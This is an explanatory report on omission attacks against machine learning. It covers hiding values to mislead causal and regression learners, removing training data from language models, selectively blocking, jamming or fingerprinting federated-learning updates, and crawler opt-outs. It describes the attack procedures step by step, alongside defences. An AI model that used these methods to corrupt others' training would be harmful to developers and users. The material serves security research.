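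The attacker had to withhold 40% of the data, though. They could withhold only 29% by deleting 286 of the 350 no-no records (dirty water, no herons). Herons would then be present at 70% of both clean and dirty wetlands, but the proportion of wetlands with clean water would rise from 50% to 70%, which might look odd to anyone who knows the region. To hide the connection while keeping the proportions of wetlands with clean water and with herons both at 50%, an attacker must withhold at least 40% of the data.

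Erasing a rare group requires withholding much less data, only the group's own share, which is 1% if ten of the 1,000 wetlands are salt marshes. Hiding a weak relationship also takes little omission. If clean water and herons agreed in only 52% of the records, withholding 4% would make them look independent. Omission alone therefore works well for hiding rare groups or weak relationships, but poorly for hiding a strong pattern that runs through the whole dataset.

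Koyuncu and colleagues usually hide individual values and leave the rest of the record in place, so the result looks like ordinary missing data. Only the variables in the relationship need gaps. They proved that, under this attack, no model fits the observed data better than the attacker's false one if the learner assumes that data is missing at random and chooses the model with the best fit. The proof assumes unlimited data and that the rest of the false model matches the true one.

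### Tests on causal learning

With a finite dataset, rejection sampling gives the attacker little control over how much data is hidden. Koyuncu and colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to choose which values to hide. The network simulates the learner's procedure, searches for gaps that lead the learner to the false model, and is penalized for each value it hides.

In a simulation with three variables and 1,000 records, the network hid 40% of the values in two columns, or 27% of all the data. The targeted arrow disappeared in every trial with each of the four learning methods. Hiding the same amount at random never removed it.

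Rejection sampling gave less convincing results in a test on six simulated variables and 50,000 records. The relationship had a strength of 0.4, and one of the learning programs ignores anything weaker than 0.3, so the attacker only tried to reduce the strength to 0.25. Even so, the attacker had to hide 70% of the rows in the two columns. The arrow always disappeared when the learner used the kind of method the attack was designed for, but it disappeared in only 5% of trials with a method based on statistical tests of independence. Hiding that much data at random sometimes removed the arrow too.

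The study's only real dataset had 853 measurements of 11 proteins in cells. The attacker hid half the values for three of the proteins, about 14% of all the data, and removed the arrow in 70% to 100% of trials. Random gaps removed it in 15% to 100% of trials, depending on the learning method. The methods were already unreliable on data this noisy, and the attack made them worse.

### Making a real effect look insignificant

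Many more people use ordinary regression than causal structure learning. In a follow-up, *Exploiting the Data Gap*, Koyuncu, Gittens and colleagues (2024) tried to make an important variable in a regression model look irrelevant. They measured success by the variable's p-value, the probability of finding a relationship at least that strong by chance if none existed. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

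They used four standard datasets and attacked one clearly significant variable in each: income in Californian house prices, alcohol in wine quality, sex in diabetes progression, and the instalment rate in German credit risk. Whenever the attacker correctly anticipated how the learner would handle missing values, the variable became insignificant. Hiding the same number of values at random never had this effect. In most cases the attacker hid between 4.5% and 18.1% of the variable's values, but two of the attacks on the housing data needed about 40%.

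How much the attacker had to hide depended on how the learner handled the gaps. Under complete-case analysis, the learner discards every record with a gap, so hiding a value deletes the whole record. Under mean imputation, the learner fills each gap with the column's average. The attacker needed gaps in only 5.5% of the wine records under mean imputation, compared with 14.9% under complete-case analysis, and in 18.1% of the housing records, compared with 40.2%. A likely reason is that imputation alters records instead of deleting them. If the attacker hides the income of a rich district with expensive houses, the learner creates a false record of a district with average income and expensive houses. The limits on what removal alone can achieve then no longer apply, even though the attacker has forged nothing.

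The attacks didn't always work when the learner handled missing values with a method the attacker hadn't expected. Attacks designed for mean imputation often failed against other methods, while those designed for complete-case analysis usually still worked. The most robust method was MICE, a popular program that predicts each missing value from the other columns. It kept income and alcohol significant under every attack, but failed on the diabetes and credit data. Koyuncu and colleagues ran MICE with a single set of predictions, and note that combining several sets might weaken the attacks.

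A learner with some complete data could sometimes have noticed a problem by checking the model's accuracy. On the housing data, the attacker's false model had about 40% more error than the true one. On the wine data, though, accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 72.2%, because the other variables made up for the loss of alcohol as a predictor.

Koyuncu and colleagues also tested two data-valuation defences, KNN-Shapley and LAVA, which score each training example against a small, clean dataset and discard the worst-scoring ones. KNN-Shapley made income significant again after discarding 30% of the housing data, but the model as a whole was still six to seven times closer to the attacker's false model than to the true one. LAVA failed on the wine data even after discarding half of it. Both defences were built to find harmful examples that an attacker has added. They cannot restore missing examples,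 and discarding more data may remove some of the remaining evidence.

### Deliberate removal in language models

The models in these experiments are all tiny compared with a modern language model. The best evidence on how omission affects larger models comes from developers who remove training data to keep a model from learning something dangerous.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For some models, they first removed documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their stricter filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.

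On tests where the model had to judge each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance on the missing subject. Apart from small variations, they matched the unfiltered model on everything else O'Brien and colleagues measured. If an attacker had removed the documents, the usual tests of general ability would not have revealed the removal.

The gap also largely persisted through 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues count this as a success, because it stops people who download the model from restoring the knowledge. But a developer who discovers an omission attack after training might not be able to repair the damage with a short round of extra training. The developer could still supply the missing information when the model is in use, because the filtered models answered well when given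 the relevant passage.

O'Brien and colleagues expected that adding false information about the subject would suppress the knowledge further. They had another model rewrite scientific documents with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and training the filtered models on the false documents often raised their test scores. They suggest that the documents may have taught the models enough about biology to guess better. The false documents may also have been too inconsistent to teach the models anything coherent.

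Omitting data on a subject can set larger models back further than smaller ones, relative to unfiltered models of the same size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found this with two ways of removing medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They measured how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. When they removed whole documents, their largest model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. When they removed individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred, it did only as well as one trained with a seven-thousandth.

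The smaller figure is more relevant to omission attacks, because an attacker who can only block files can't cut words out of a document.

These experiments make it plausible that an omission attack could keep a large model from learning about a chosen subject. They don't show that an attacker could make the model get one chosen input wrong, as Barash and colleagues did with small learners, or draw a particular false conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues had the entire dataset on their own machines and could search every document in it. Few attackers have that much access, and one who controls a few websites or a network link can remove only the data those sites host or that link carries.

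### Copies of the missing information

An omission attack can fail if the learner gets the information from other copies, or even from fragments. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English text, picked up some basic French from stray phrases in that text. An attacker who removes every document about a subject may still miss a sentence about it in a document about something else.

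A developer's own filters affect how much information survives an attacker's omissions. Developers commonly discard low-quality web pages before training, but *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that large models with enough training tolerate such pages and even benefit from them. If so, a developer could keep far more of the web, and a badly written page might preserve a fact that an attacker had removed from a better one. The study didn't test deliberate omission, so this is only a possibility.

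Developers also remove duplicates. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes deleting duplicate and near-duplicate text before training so that the model is less likely to memorise it. An attacker who blocks data before this step has to block every copy, because any copy that gets through can take the place of the others, whereas an attacker with access to the finished dataset may only have to delete one.

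The attacker also has to know what the other copies are. The attackers in Barash and colleagues' experiments and in both studies of adversarial missingness had access to all the data. Someone who takes down a single website can't be sure that its heron pictures were the closest ones to the target, or that the learner doesn't have them from elsewhere. A public list of addresses helps only if the learner uses no other data.

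This uncertainty mostly disappears when the data has only one source. No website has a copy of a sensor's readings. The same is true of the updates that a phone sends in federated learning, where devices keep their data and send a central server only the changes that their data would make to the model.

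## Can a network attacker block data without breaking encryption?

An attacker who controls a router can discard encrypted traffic without being able to read it. Networks carry data in packets, small units that each have a destination address, and every router on the way has to read that address to forward the packet. Encryption hides the contents and exposes any change to them, but it can't make a router pass the packet on.

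When a packet doesn't arrive, the sender usually sends it again, so the attacker has to keep discarding the repeats until one side gives up. On a wireless link, an attacker without access to any router can block data by jamming, which is transmitting noise that drowns out the signal.

Encryption limits which data an attacker can single out. If a downloader fetches 50 pictures from the birdwatcher's website over one encrypted connection, someone at a router can't easily tell which packets carry the flying heron. If the attacker keeps discarding some of the packets, the connection will probably break, and the other pictures may be lost too. An attacker can target a particular sender much more easily than a particular example. This makes federated learning a good target, because each device sends its whole contribution to a round of training as one upload.

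### What encrypted traffic reveals

An observer can still see the traffic metadata: who is communicating, how much they send, in which direction and when. *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning for IoT* (2026), a survey of learning on connected devices, warns that the volume and timing of model updates can show which devices are taking part in training. The risk is greater on low-bandwidth networks, where traffic is so sparse that single transmissions stand out.

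The size of an upload is also a clue to the model. Each parameter usually takes four bytes, so an update for a model with 10 million parameters is about 40 megabytes. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) recorded encrypted traffic at a Wi-Fi access point while three devices trained models together. Their program used about five minutes of packet sizes and timings to tell convolutional networks, which mostly process images, from recurrent networks, which process sequences such as heart readings. Its F1 score, which penalises both misses and false alarms, was at least 98% on familiar kinds of model and about 90% when unfamiliar ones were mixed in. The researchers assumed that each device kept the same hardware address throughout, although some devices now change theirs at random.

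On a 5G network, an outsider can't see separate packets, but the base station broadcasts unencrypted scheduling messages that set when and how much each device transmits. *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026) decoded these messages with a radio receiver. The devices' temporary identifiers changed during the recording, but a program correctly matched all eight to the three devices. It then distinguished three model families with an F1 score of 93%.

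The same program recognised only 11% of unfamiliar traffic as unfamiliar and assigned the other 89% to one of the three families. That would be a serious weakness in a real cell, where most traffic has nothing to do with federated learning. Padding the updates to a fixed size wasn't much of a defence. It added between 14% and 89% to the traffic, and the program still identified about 80% of the padded samples because the timing of training remained visible.

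An attacker can use metadata to learn who is training a model and roughly what kind of model it is, but not which phone holds a particular kind of data, such as pictures of herons. The attacker can only learn that by watching how the model changes.

### Where an attacker can block traffic

| Method | Access needed | Traffic within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Wireless jamming | A transmitter near the receiver | Devices within radio range |
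| Router compromise | Control of a router, by breaking in or by operating it | Everything that crosses the router, often from many devices |
| Route hijacking | Control of a network whose route announcements other networks accept | Traffic to whole blocks of addresses, possibly from far away |
| Control of a relay | Control of a computer or sensor that passes on other devices' messages | Devices that send through that relay |

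*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) compares most of these options. Jamming is hard to defend against, but jamming devices scattered over a wide area would take a lot of equipment. Routers are harder to compromise but may carry the traffic of many devices. Relays are somewhat easier to compromise because they are typically ordinary computers, and their reach depends on how many devices use them.

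Severi and colleagues mention route hijacking but don't describe it. The internet consists of separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach. A network that falsely announces a route attracts traffic meant for someone else and can then discard it. The hijacker doesn't have to be near the victim, but the announcement is visible to other networks. To block only a few devices, the hijacker would also have to deliver everyone else's traffic, or the whole service would visibly fail.

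Severi and colleagues point out that a government or company could exploit the network that serves a particular region without needing to break in anywhere. For example, it could censor a word-prediction model by blocking contributions in a minority language.

In many sensor networks, the sensors relay each other's messages, so a compromised sensor becomes an on-path attacker. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Routing Vulnerabilities and Defense Strategies in IoT Networks* (2024) describes selective forwarding, in which a compromised node discards packets of a certain type, source, destination or content and passes on the rest to avoid suspicion. Encryption between the sensor and the learner would prevent the node from selecting packets by content, but not by source.

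A node that discards everything it receives is called a black hole. According to *Resilient networking in wireless sensor networks* (2010), attackers try to place malicious nodes close to the base station, where more traffic passes. As a defence, neighbouring nodes can listen to check that a node forwards what it receives, or the network can send messages along several paths, though this takes much more energy. Severi and colleagues doubt that network defences generally stop an attacker who drops only a few chosen updates. The organisation running the training often doesn't control the network anyway.

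### A round of federated learning

Suppose a birdwatching app on 100 phones contains a model that identifies birds. The photographs stay on the phones, and the app's developer runs a central server. In the standard procedure, federated averaging, each round of training goes as follows:

1. The server picks some of the phones at random, say 10, and sends them the current model.
2. Each of these phones trains the model on its own photographs.
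3. Each phone sends back an update, the changes that training made to the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

If *f*ₜ₋₁ is the model before round *t* and *U*ᵢ is the update from phone *i*, the new model is

*f*ₜ = *f*ₜ₋₁ + η(*U*₁ + … + *U*ₘ)/*m*,

where *m* is the number of phones in the round. Here η is the learning rate, which sets how far the model moves each time, and not a share of contaminated data.

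Phones often run out of battery or lose their signal, so the server has to work without some of the updates. In the experiments by Severi and colleagues, the server averages whichever updates arrive, so an attacker who blocks a phone's upload removes all of that phone's photographs from that round of training.

### Finding the devices worth blocking

Severi and colleagues' attacker wants the model to fail on one class, such as herons, and to work normally on everything else. Only a few phones may hold many heron pictures, so the attacker tries to find those phones and block only them. The study considers three levels of visibility:

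- With plain communication, the attacker can read every update. Severi and colleagues don't expect this in practice and include it to find the maximum possible damage.
- With encrypted communication, the attacker can see which phones take part in each round but can't read their updates.
- With limited encrypted communication, the attacker can see only a fixed subset of the phones.

In all three cases, the attacker also gets a copy of the shared model after every round. They can do this by joining as an ordinary participant, without breaking any encryption. They also need their own heron pictures to test the model on.

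The test measures the model's loss, a number that is higher the worse its predictions are. When updates are readable, the attacker gives phone *j* in round *t* the score

*L* = loss(*f*ₜ₋₁) − loss(*f*ₜʲ),

where *f*ₜʲ is the model after training on that phone alone and both losses are for the attacker's heron pictures. A high score means that the phone's data made the model better at herons. When updates are encrypted, the attacker knows only the combined model *f*ₜ, so they use its loss in place of the second term and give every phone in the round the same score.

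Suppose the loss on herons is 2.0 before a round and 1.7 after it. With encryption, all ten phones score 0.3, even if one of them caused the whole improvement. That phone might score 0.9 without encryption, and the others about zero. The attacker averages each phone's scores over all the rounds it took part in and selects the phones with the highest averages. Phones with no heron data that shared a round with a useful phone should gradually fall behind.

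After a set number of rounds, the attacker starts dropping every update from the selected phones. The attacker keeps scoring phones during this phase and can revise the list. Blocking the wrong phone has little effect on the model, according to Severi and colleagues.

### How long the attacker has to wait

The attacker can't score a phone before it has taken part. Suppose *k* of the *n* phones hold herons, the server picks *m* phones per round, and the attacker wants to see *j* of the *k* heron phones. While *i* heron phones remain unseen, an average round includes *mi*/*n* of them, so the next one takes about *n*/(*mi*) rounds to appear. Adding up these waits gives

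(*n*/*m*)(*H*ₖ − *H*ₖ₋ⱼ),

where *H*ₖ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*.

If 10 of 100 phones are heron phones and each round uses 10 phones, the first heron phone takes about 1 round to appear, and the next four take another 1.11, 1.25, 1.43 and 1.67 rounds respectively, so the attacker sees five after about 6.5 rounds. Seeing all ten takes about 29 rounds, including 10 spent waiting for the last phone.

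An attacker who can read individual updates can more or less recognise a heron phone as soon as they see its update. Encryption slows this down because the attacker learns only whether the round as a whole helped. The clearest evidence comes from rounds in which the model doesn't get better at herons, since probably none of the phones in them has heron pictures. In the example, only about a third of rounds include no heron phone, so an attacker would need well over 100 rounds to rule out all 90 of the other phones this way, even if they could always recognise such rounds.

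An attacker who accepts some mistakes can begin much sooner. In one experiment, 15 of 60 clients (participating devices) held the target class. By round 20, the attacker had found all 15 with readable updates but only 9 with encrypted ones, and the encrypted figure reached almost 12 by round 70. Encryption made more difference in a test on handwritten digits, where 15 of 100 clients held the target class. By round 30, the attacker had found about 14 of them with readable updates but fewer than 5 with encrypted ones.

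While the attacker waits, the model learns the target class, so Severi and colleagues started dropping encrypted updates at round 30 as a compromise.

### What dropping did to the models

In one experiment, 60 clients trained a model to sort encyclopedia articles into 14 categories. Of these clients, 15 held articles from the target category, and the attacker blocked 5 clients. In the combined attack, the attacker also controlled 5 malicious clients, which trained on mislabelled articles and multiplied their updates by ten. The table shows the model's accuracy on the target category after 300 rounds.

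| Situation | Updates readable | Updates encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87% | 87% |
| 5 clients blocked | 17% | 22% |
| 5 clients blocked, with the up-sampling defence | 96% | 97% |
| 5 clients blocked and 5 poisoning | 0% | 0% |
| Combined attack, with up-sampling and clipping | 94% | 95% |

The fall from 87% to 17% in Severi and colleagues' summary is for updates the attacker can read. Encryption made little difference here, since accuracy still fell to 22%. In the encrypted case, the model's accuracy over all 14 categories fell only from 96% to 92%.

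The attack's effect depended heavily on which clients the attacker blocked. In a shorter test on another category, blocking 5 clients at random left accuracy almost unchanged at about 54%, while blocking 5 chosen with the loss scores under encryption reduced it from 53% to 6%.

The harm may seem large for an attack that removes at most a third of the useful clients. Severi and colleagues suggest that on complex tasks the model forgets the target class during rounds in which no client has examples of it. Blocking 5 of the 15 clients raises the share of such rounds from about 4% to about 14%, which could partly explain the harm. If so, the order in which the data arrives matters as well as the amount.

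Other tests showed much weaker effects. In a digit test with encrypted traffic, blocking 10 clients lowered accuracy on the target digit only from 96% to 94%, probably in part because the attacker had picked many clients that had no examples of that digit. In a test on pictures of clothing, blocking 5 clients lowered accuracy on one class from 95% to 94%. The damage was usually greater when the class was difficult for the model or when fewer clients had examples of it.

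An attacker who sees only some of the clients could still do harm. In another clothing test, the attacker saw only 20 of the 60 clients, couldn't read their updates and blocked 10 of them. Accuracy on the target class fell by about 43% in relative terms, which would take it from 55% to roughly 31%. The attacker did better when the visible clients were more likely to include those holding the target class.

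The fall to 0% in the combined attack is weaker evidence about blocking, because the attack also used poisoning, which requires control of participating devices. On the digits, poisoning did more damage than blocking when the server had no defence. Clipping, in which the server shrinks any update above a fixed size, reversed this in at least one case, because malicious clients gain much less by multiplying their updates. With clipping and readable updates, blocking 7 clients cut accuracy on one digit from 80% to 59%, poisoning through 7 clients cut it to 66%, and doing both cut it to 40%.

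### The up-sampling defence

Severi and colleagues' defence uses the attacker's method. The server uses its own examples to score clients on a class it wants to protect, then picks the highest-scoring clients twice as often. If it does this for 15 of 60 clients, their share of all selections rises from a quarter to half, and the server picks each of the others a third less often.

The defence has the server pick the useful clients it can still reach more often, but it doesn't recover the blocked updates. In the test on articles, the attacker had left at least 10 of the 15 useful clients alone. Picking these clients more often would have helped even without an attack, which explains how accuracy could rise to 96%, above the 87% without an attack. In a digit test where only 9 clients held the target class and the attacker could read the updates, blocking 6 clients cut accuracy from 92% to 25%,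 and the defence raised it to only 76%. The defence would presumably fail if the attacker could block all the useful clients.

The defence also assumes that the server has examples of the class under attack and that its operator knows to check that class. The operator could check every species in the birdwatching app, but might not think to check herons in flight separately from other herons.

Up-sampling works best when the server can read individual updates and the attacker can't. To protect users' privacy, some systems use cryptography that reveals only the combined result to the server, which then has no more information than the attacker. In one test of the combined attack on the digits, up-sampling and clipping kept accuracy at 94% when the server could read individual updates but only at 84% when it couldn't. Without clipping, malicious clients can still ruin the model. Up-sampling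 alone left the article classifier at 5% accuracy or less against the combined attack.

### Jamming uploads and downloads

In wireless federated learning, an attacker can jam two transmissions, the client's upload and the server's download. Shi and Sagduyu (2022), in *Jamming Attacks on Federated Learning in Wireless Networks*, simulated ten radio sensors learning to tell two kinds of signal apart, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without jamming, the shared model was 94.4% accurate after 100 rounds.

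Jamming one sensor's uploads in every round lowered accuracy to 84.8% in the worst case, but made hardly any difference for most of the sensors. The worst case came from jamming the sensor whose own model was the least accurate on the common test, at 64.3%. Shi and Sagduyu think such a sensor probably has unusual data that the others lack.

Jamming one sensor's downloads lowered accuracy to as little as 63.1%. The sensor no longer receives the shared model, so it keeps training its own old version and sends the result to the server, which averages it in with the others. A genuine client therefore sends misleading updates, even though the attacker has only blocked messages. For downloads, the most damaging target was the sensor whose own model was most accurate. The choice of target mattered even more than for uploads, and jamming the least accurate sensor's downloads raised accuracy to 96.2%.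 A server might prevent the damage by rejecting updates based on an outdated model, but it would then lose that sensor's data.

The attacker needs to know how accurate each client's own model is, which encrypted traffic wouldn't directly reveal. Shi and Sagduyu found that the ranking of clients settles after about three rounds.

Some networks have no server, and each device averages its model with those of its neighbours. Shi, Sagduyu and Erpek (2023), in *Jamming Attacks on Decentralized Federated Learning in General Multi-Hop Wireless Networks*, simulated 20 such devices at random locations. Their attacker looks for the smallest set of links that would split the network in two, because information can otherwise bypass a jammed link.

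Two well-placed jammers with limited range, which together blocked up to about a quarter of the links, reduced the devices' average accuracy from 94.9% to 76.8%. Jamming random links within range reduced it only to 93.0%. Jamming the whole network, which left each device to learn alone, reduced it to 72.0%, so jamming carefully chosen links did almost as much damage. A simpler method, which targets devices with few neighbours, worked about as well.

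*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cars that exchange models directly. Jamming the cars that had the best models did more harm than jamming at random. Average accuracy was 68% when every link was cut.

### When the server waits

These results depend on the server or the neighbours continuing without the missing update. A synchronous server that waits for every selected client can't lose data this way, but a single jammed client delays all the others. In the 5G tests by Shuvo and colleagues, jamming one client that was training an image model lengthened the affected rounds from an average of 44 seconds to 243. Training took about two and a half times as long overall, and the final accuracy was almost unchanged.

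An asynchronous server updates the model whenever any client's contribution arrives. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey, lists asynchronous training as a defence against jamming because training can continue when some updates are late or lost. In the same 5G tests, however, jamming still harmed models trained this way. The model's loss kept rising for about 15 updates after one short burst of jamming stopped, although accuracy recovered by the end. Longer jamming of the image model left its loss far above normal.

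An attacker may be able to delay training by slowing a connection without cutting it completely. In the Wi-Fi tests, Shuvo and colleagues took away two-thirds of the bandwidth that chosen clients needed. Slowing one client more than doubled the time an image model took to reach 90% accuracy under synchronous training, and slowing several clients under asynchronous training made it take about four times as long. Recurrent models took only about 20% longer. When the attacker mistook an image model for a recurrent one and therefore slowed only one client, the attack caused almost no delay, so metadata that helped identify the model type was useful to the attacker here.

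### Blocking at the server's own machine

An attacker who controls the receiving computer can still drop an encrypted update when it arrives. Some federated systems run the server's program in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor whose contents the computer's operator can't read or change. But the operator still controls everything that goes in and out, and *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an operator can use this control to exclude chosen clients.

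In their test, the server picked 50 of 100 clients per round to train an image classifier, and 30 of the 100 had pictures of trucks. The operator kept out 25 of those 30, and the resulting model was poor at recognising trucks. The operator doesn't need to know beforehand who has the truck pictures, because they can reset the protected program to an earlier saved state, repeat a round without certain clients and compare the resulting models. A router operator can't normally repeat a round, so this attacker can learn much faster which clients to keep out.

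Wu and colleagues propose having several servers record which updates have arrived. The lead server has to hear from enough of the others before it combines any updates, so it can't quietly leave out one that they received. This wouldn't help a client whose connection the attacker has jammed, because its update would reach none of the servers.

### Evidence from deployed systems

None of these studies documents an attack of this kind on a deployed learning system. Severi and colleagues and the jamming researchers used simulations, and both sets of fingerprinting experiments ran on testbeds with three client devices. Severi and colleagues cite precedents for the network attacks themselves: research on routing attacks against Bitcoin and a 2018 press report that Russia had compromised a core router in attacks on the US energy sector.

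The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Google uses federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, as Wu and colleagues mention, so there are real systems to attack. But to the server, a phone with blocked uploads looks like one with a poor signal, so the operator might have no reason to investigate.

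## Who can stop web data from being collected?

A web crawler is a program that collects web pages. It starts with a list of addresses, requests each page from the server that hosts it, saves the reply and adds the links on that page to its list. It may never find a page that no other page links to. Each request normally includes the crawler's name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler or CCBot for Common Crawl's.

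Many developers take pages from Common Crawl instead of crawling the web themselves. C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public datasets used to train many language models, all include filtered text from its monthly snapshots. If a site owner blocks Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, the site's pages will be missing from later snapshots and from datasets made only from those snapshots, unless another site has copied them.

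### Requests that a crawler can ignore

A site owner can ask crawlers to stay away by putting a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address on the site. The file names particular crawlers, or addresses all of them, and lists what they should not fetch. A compliant crawler reads the file first and follows it. The server doesn't enforce the file, so a crawler that ignores it still gets the page. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, note that the file isn't legally enforceable, though all major search engines respect it. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a large empirical study, found that scrapers in general obey it only selectively.

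Such signals carry more legal weight in the European Union. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, explains that EU copyright law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect these opt-outs.

Site owners usually block crawlers by name, which lets through any they don't list. Longpre and colleagues found that in April 2024, the sites that fully blocked OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens from C4's largest sites, compared with 13.3% for Common Crawl and 4.1% for Meta. A site that blocks OpenAI's GPTBot but not Common Crawl's CCBot still ends up in Common Crawl, where OpenAI or anyone else can download it. Many sites still left CCBot unblocked in October 2026. Lawenda found that, of the sites that opted out by naming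 crawlers, between 18% (in Hungary) and 53% (in Poland) blocked CCBot.

A site's opt-out from AI training may have been set by its web-shop platform or hosting company rather than its owner. Lawenda crawled 3.4 million sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German country domains and traced each opt-out to whoever set it by comparing the files with templates from these companies. Company defaults accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other countries. When a company opted its customers out by default, 60% to 95% of its sites had the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% when owners had to switch it on. A single platform can therefore opt thousands of shops out of AI training without their owners considering the question.

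Some owners forbid crawling in their terms of service instead. Longpre and colleagues found that 45% to 55% of the tokens in the three datasets came from sites whose terms restrict data use in some way. Most crawlers ignore these terms, though the terms may help an owner who goes to court.

### Refusing to send the page

A server can also refuse to send a page to a crawler, either by returning an error to any request that carries the crawler's name or comes from its known addresses, or by requiring a login. Some paywalls don't stop crawlers because they send the article to everyone, then use code in the reader's browser to check for a subscription and hide the article from non-subscribers. PPC Land's *News publishers target Common Crawl* describes an investigation by The Atlantic, published in November 2025, into how Common Crawl had collected millions of paywalled news articles. Its crawler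 never ran the code that checks for a subscription.

Many sites use a content-delivery network, a company that stores copies of their pages and serves them to visitors. Because the company sees requests to all its customers' sites, it can more easily recognise a crawler that uses a false name. Cloudflare serves nearly 20% of the internet, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, so its settings can greatly affect which crawlers can collect web data.

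Few of Cloudflare's customers used to block AI crawlers. The company's *Declare your AIndependence* reports that in June 2024, AI bots visited about 39% of the million most popular sites on its network, but only 2.98% blocked or challenged them. Among the top ten sites, 40% did. Cloudflare introduced a one-click block that July. A year later, it announced in *Content Independence Day* (2025) that it was changing the default to blocking. Lawenda writes that in practice, Cloudflare asks the owners of new domains whether they want AI crawlers blocked.

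Cloudflare chief executive Matthew Prince claimed in Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare* that the company had blocked 416 billion AI bot requests between July and early December 2025. That number doesn't measure how much text developers lost, since a blocked crawler may request the same page many times and a developer may already have a copy.

Cloudflare has since introduced separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and "agent" crawlers, which fetch pages for a user. The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls* reported that Cloudflare would block training and agent crawlers by default from 15 September 2026. A crawler with several purposes gets the strictest setting that applies to it. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, collects pages for both search and training, so a publisher who blocks training crawlers would also block Googlebot and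 could lose visitors from Google.

Technical blocks can fail too. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using a disguised crawler that kept changing its IP addresses and networks to get around blocks on tens of thousands of sites. When the blocks worked, Perplexity drew on other websites and gave less specific answers. This case involved search rather than model training, but it shows how copies elsewhere can partly make up for a blocked source.

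### Removing pages from Common Crawl

The operator of a crawl can exclude a site even if the site never blocked the crawler. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published a registry of all the legal opt-out requests it had received, because many users of its data didn't know about them. Each user still has to decide whether to apply the registry.

Removing pages that are already in the archive is harder. Common Crawl says it never edits a published archive, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims*. It filters the pages' addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. Its logs show no changes to the content files since 2016. The old pages therefore remain in the archive files, and developers who downloaded those files have copies that Common Crawl can't recall.

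Publishers find this inadequate. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that the News/Media Alliance, a trade group, wrote to Common Crawl in April 2026 on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN and NBC. In June, a second group, Digital Content Next, sent a cease-and-desist letter. The group alleged that Common Crawl had told some publishers it was complying but had later said that technical costs and delays had prevented full removal, according to Search Engine Land.

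Figures on completed removals are scarce. Digital Applied's *Publishers vs Common Crawl* (2026), a marketing agency's blog post, mentions more than two million Dutch articles removed and a Danish request that was about half complete after six months. These figures are hard to reconcile with an archive that hasn't changed since 2016, unless "removed" only means hidden from the search tools.

### How much has gone missing

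Longpre and colleagues used archived web pages to track how the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma had changed their robots.txt files since 2016. They counted a token as restricted if its site fully blocked at least one of the crawlers run by five AI developers, Common Crawl or the Internet Archive. About 1% of tokens were restricted in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% in April 2024. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Nearly 45% of tokens from large news sites were restricted. The datasets already contained the text, so these numbers estimate what a new crawl would lose if it obeyed every block.

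*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 9.5% of the websites in its sample disallowed CCBot, compared with 4.0% for Googlebot.

| Date | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Tokens in three datasets from sites that block at least one listed crawler | 5% to 7% |
| April 2024 | The same, for the largest sites only | 20% to 33% |
| 2025 | Websites that disallow CCBot | 9.5% |
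| October 2026 | Sites in five European countries with any AI-training opt-out | 0.7% to 3.8% |

The low figures for 2026 don't mean that opting out has declined. Lawenda's lists consist mostly of ordinary sites, which opt out less often than popular ones. The lists also came from Common Crawl, which never records a site that has always blocked it, so sites that opt out are more likely to be missing. Lawenda compared the Slovak list with a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs.

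Opting out seems to have had little effect on models, at least at first. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) compared models trained with and without the sites that had opted out, and found minimal differences in performance as of January 2025. However, general tests can fail to detect that a model has lost knowledge of a particular subject, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models showed.

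The mix of news that remains has changed much more. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl, for pages from state media, which they define to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English crawls, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the rise came after mid-2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and pages from controlled outlets changed far less in number. Li and colleagues attribute this to publishers opting out.

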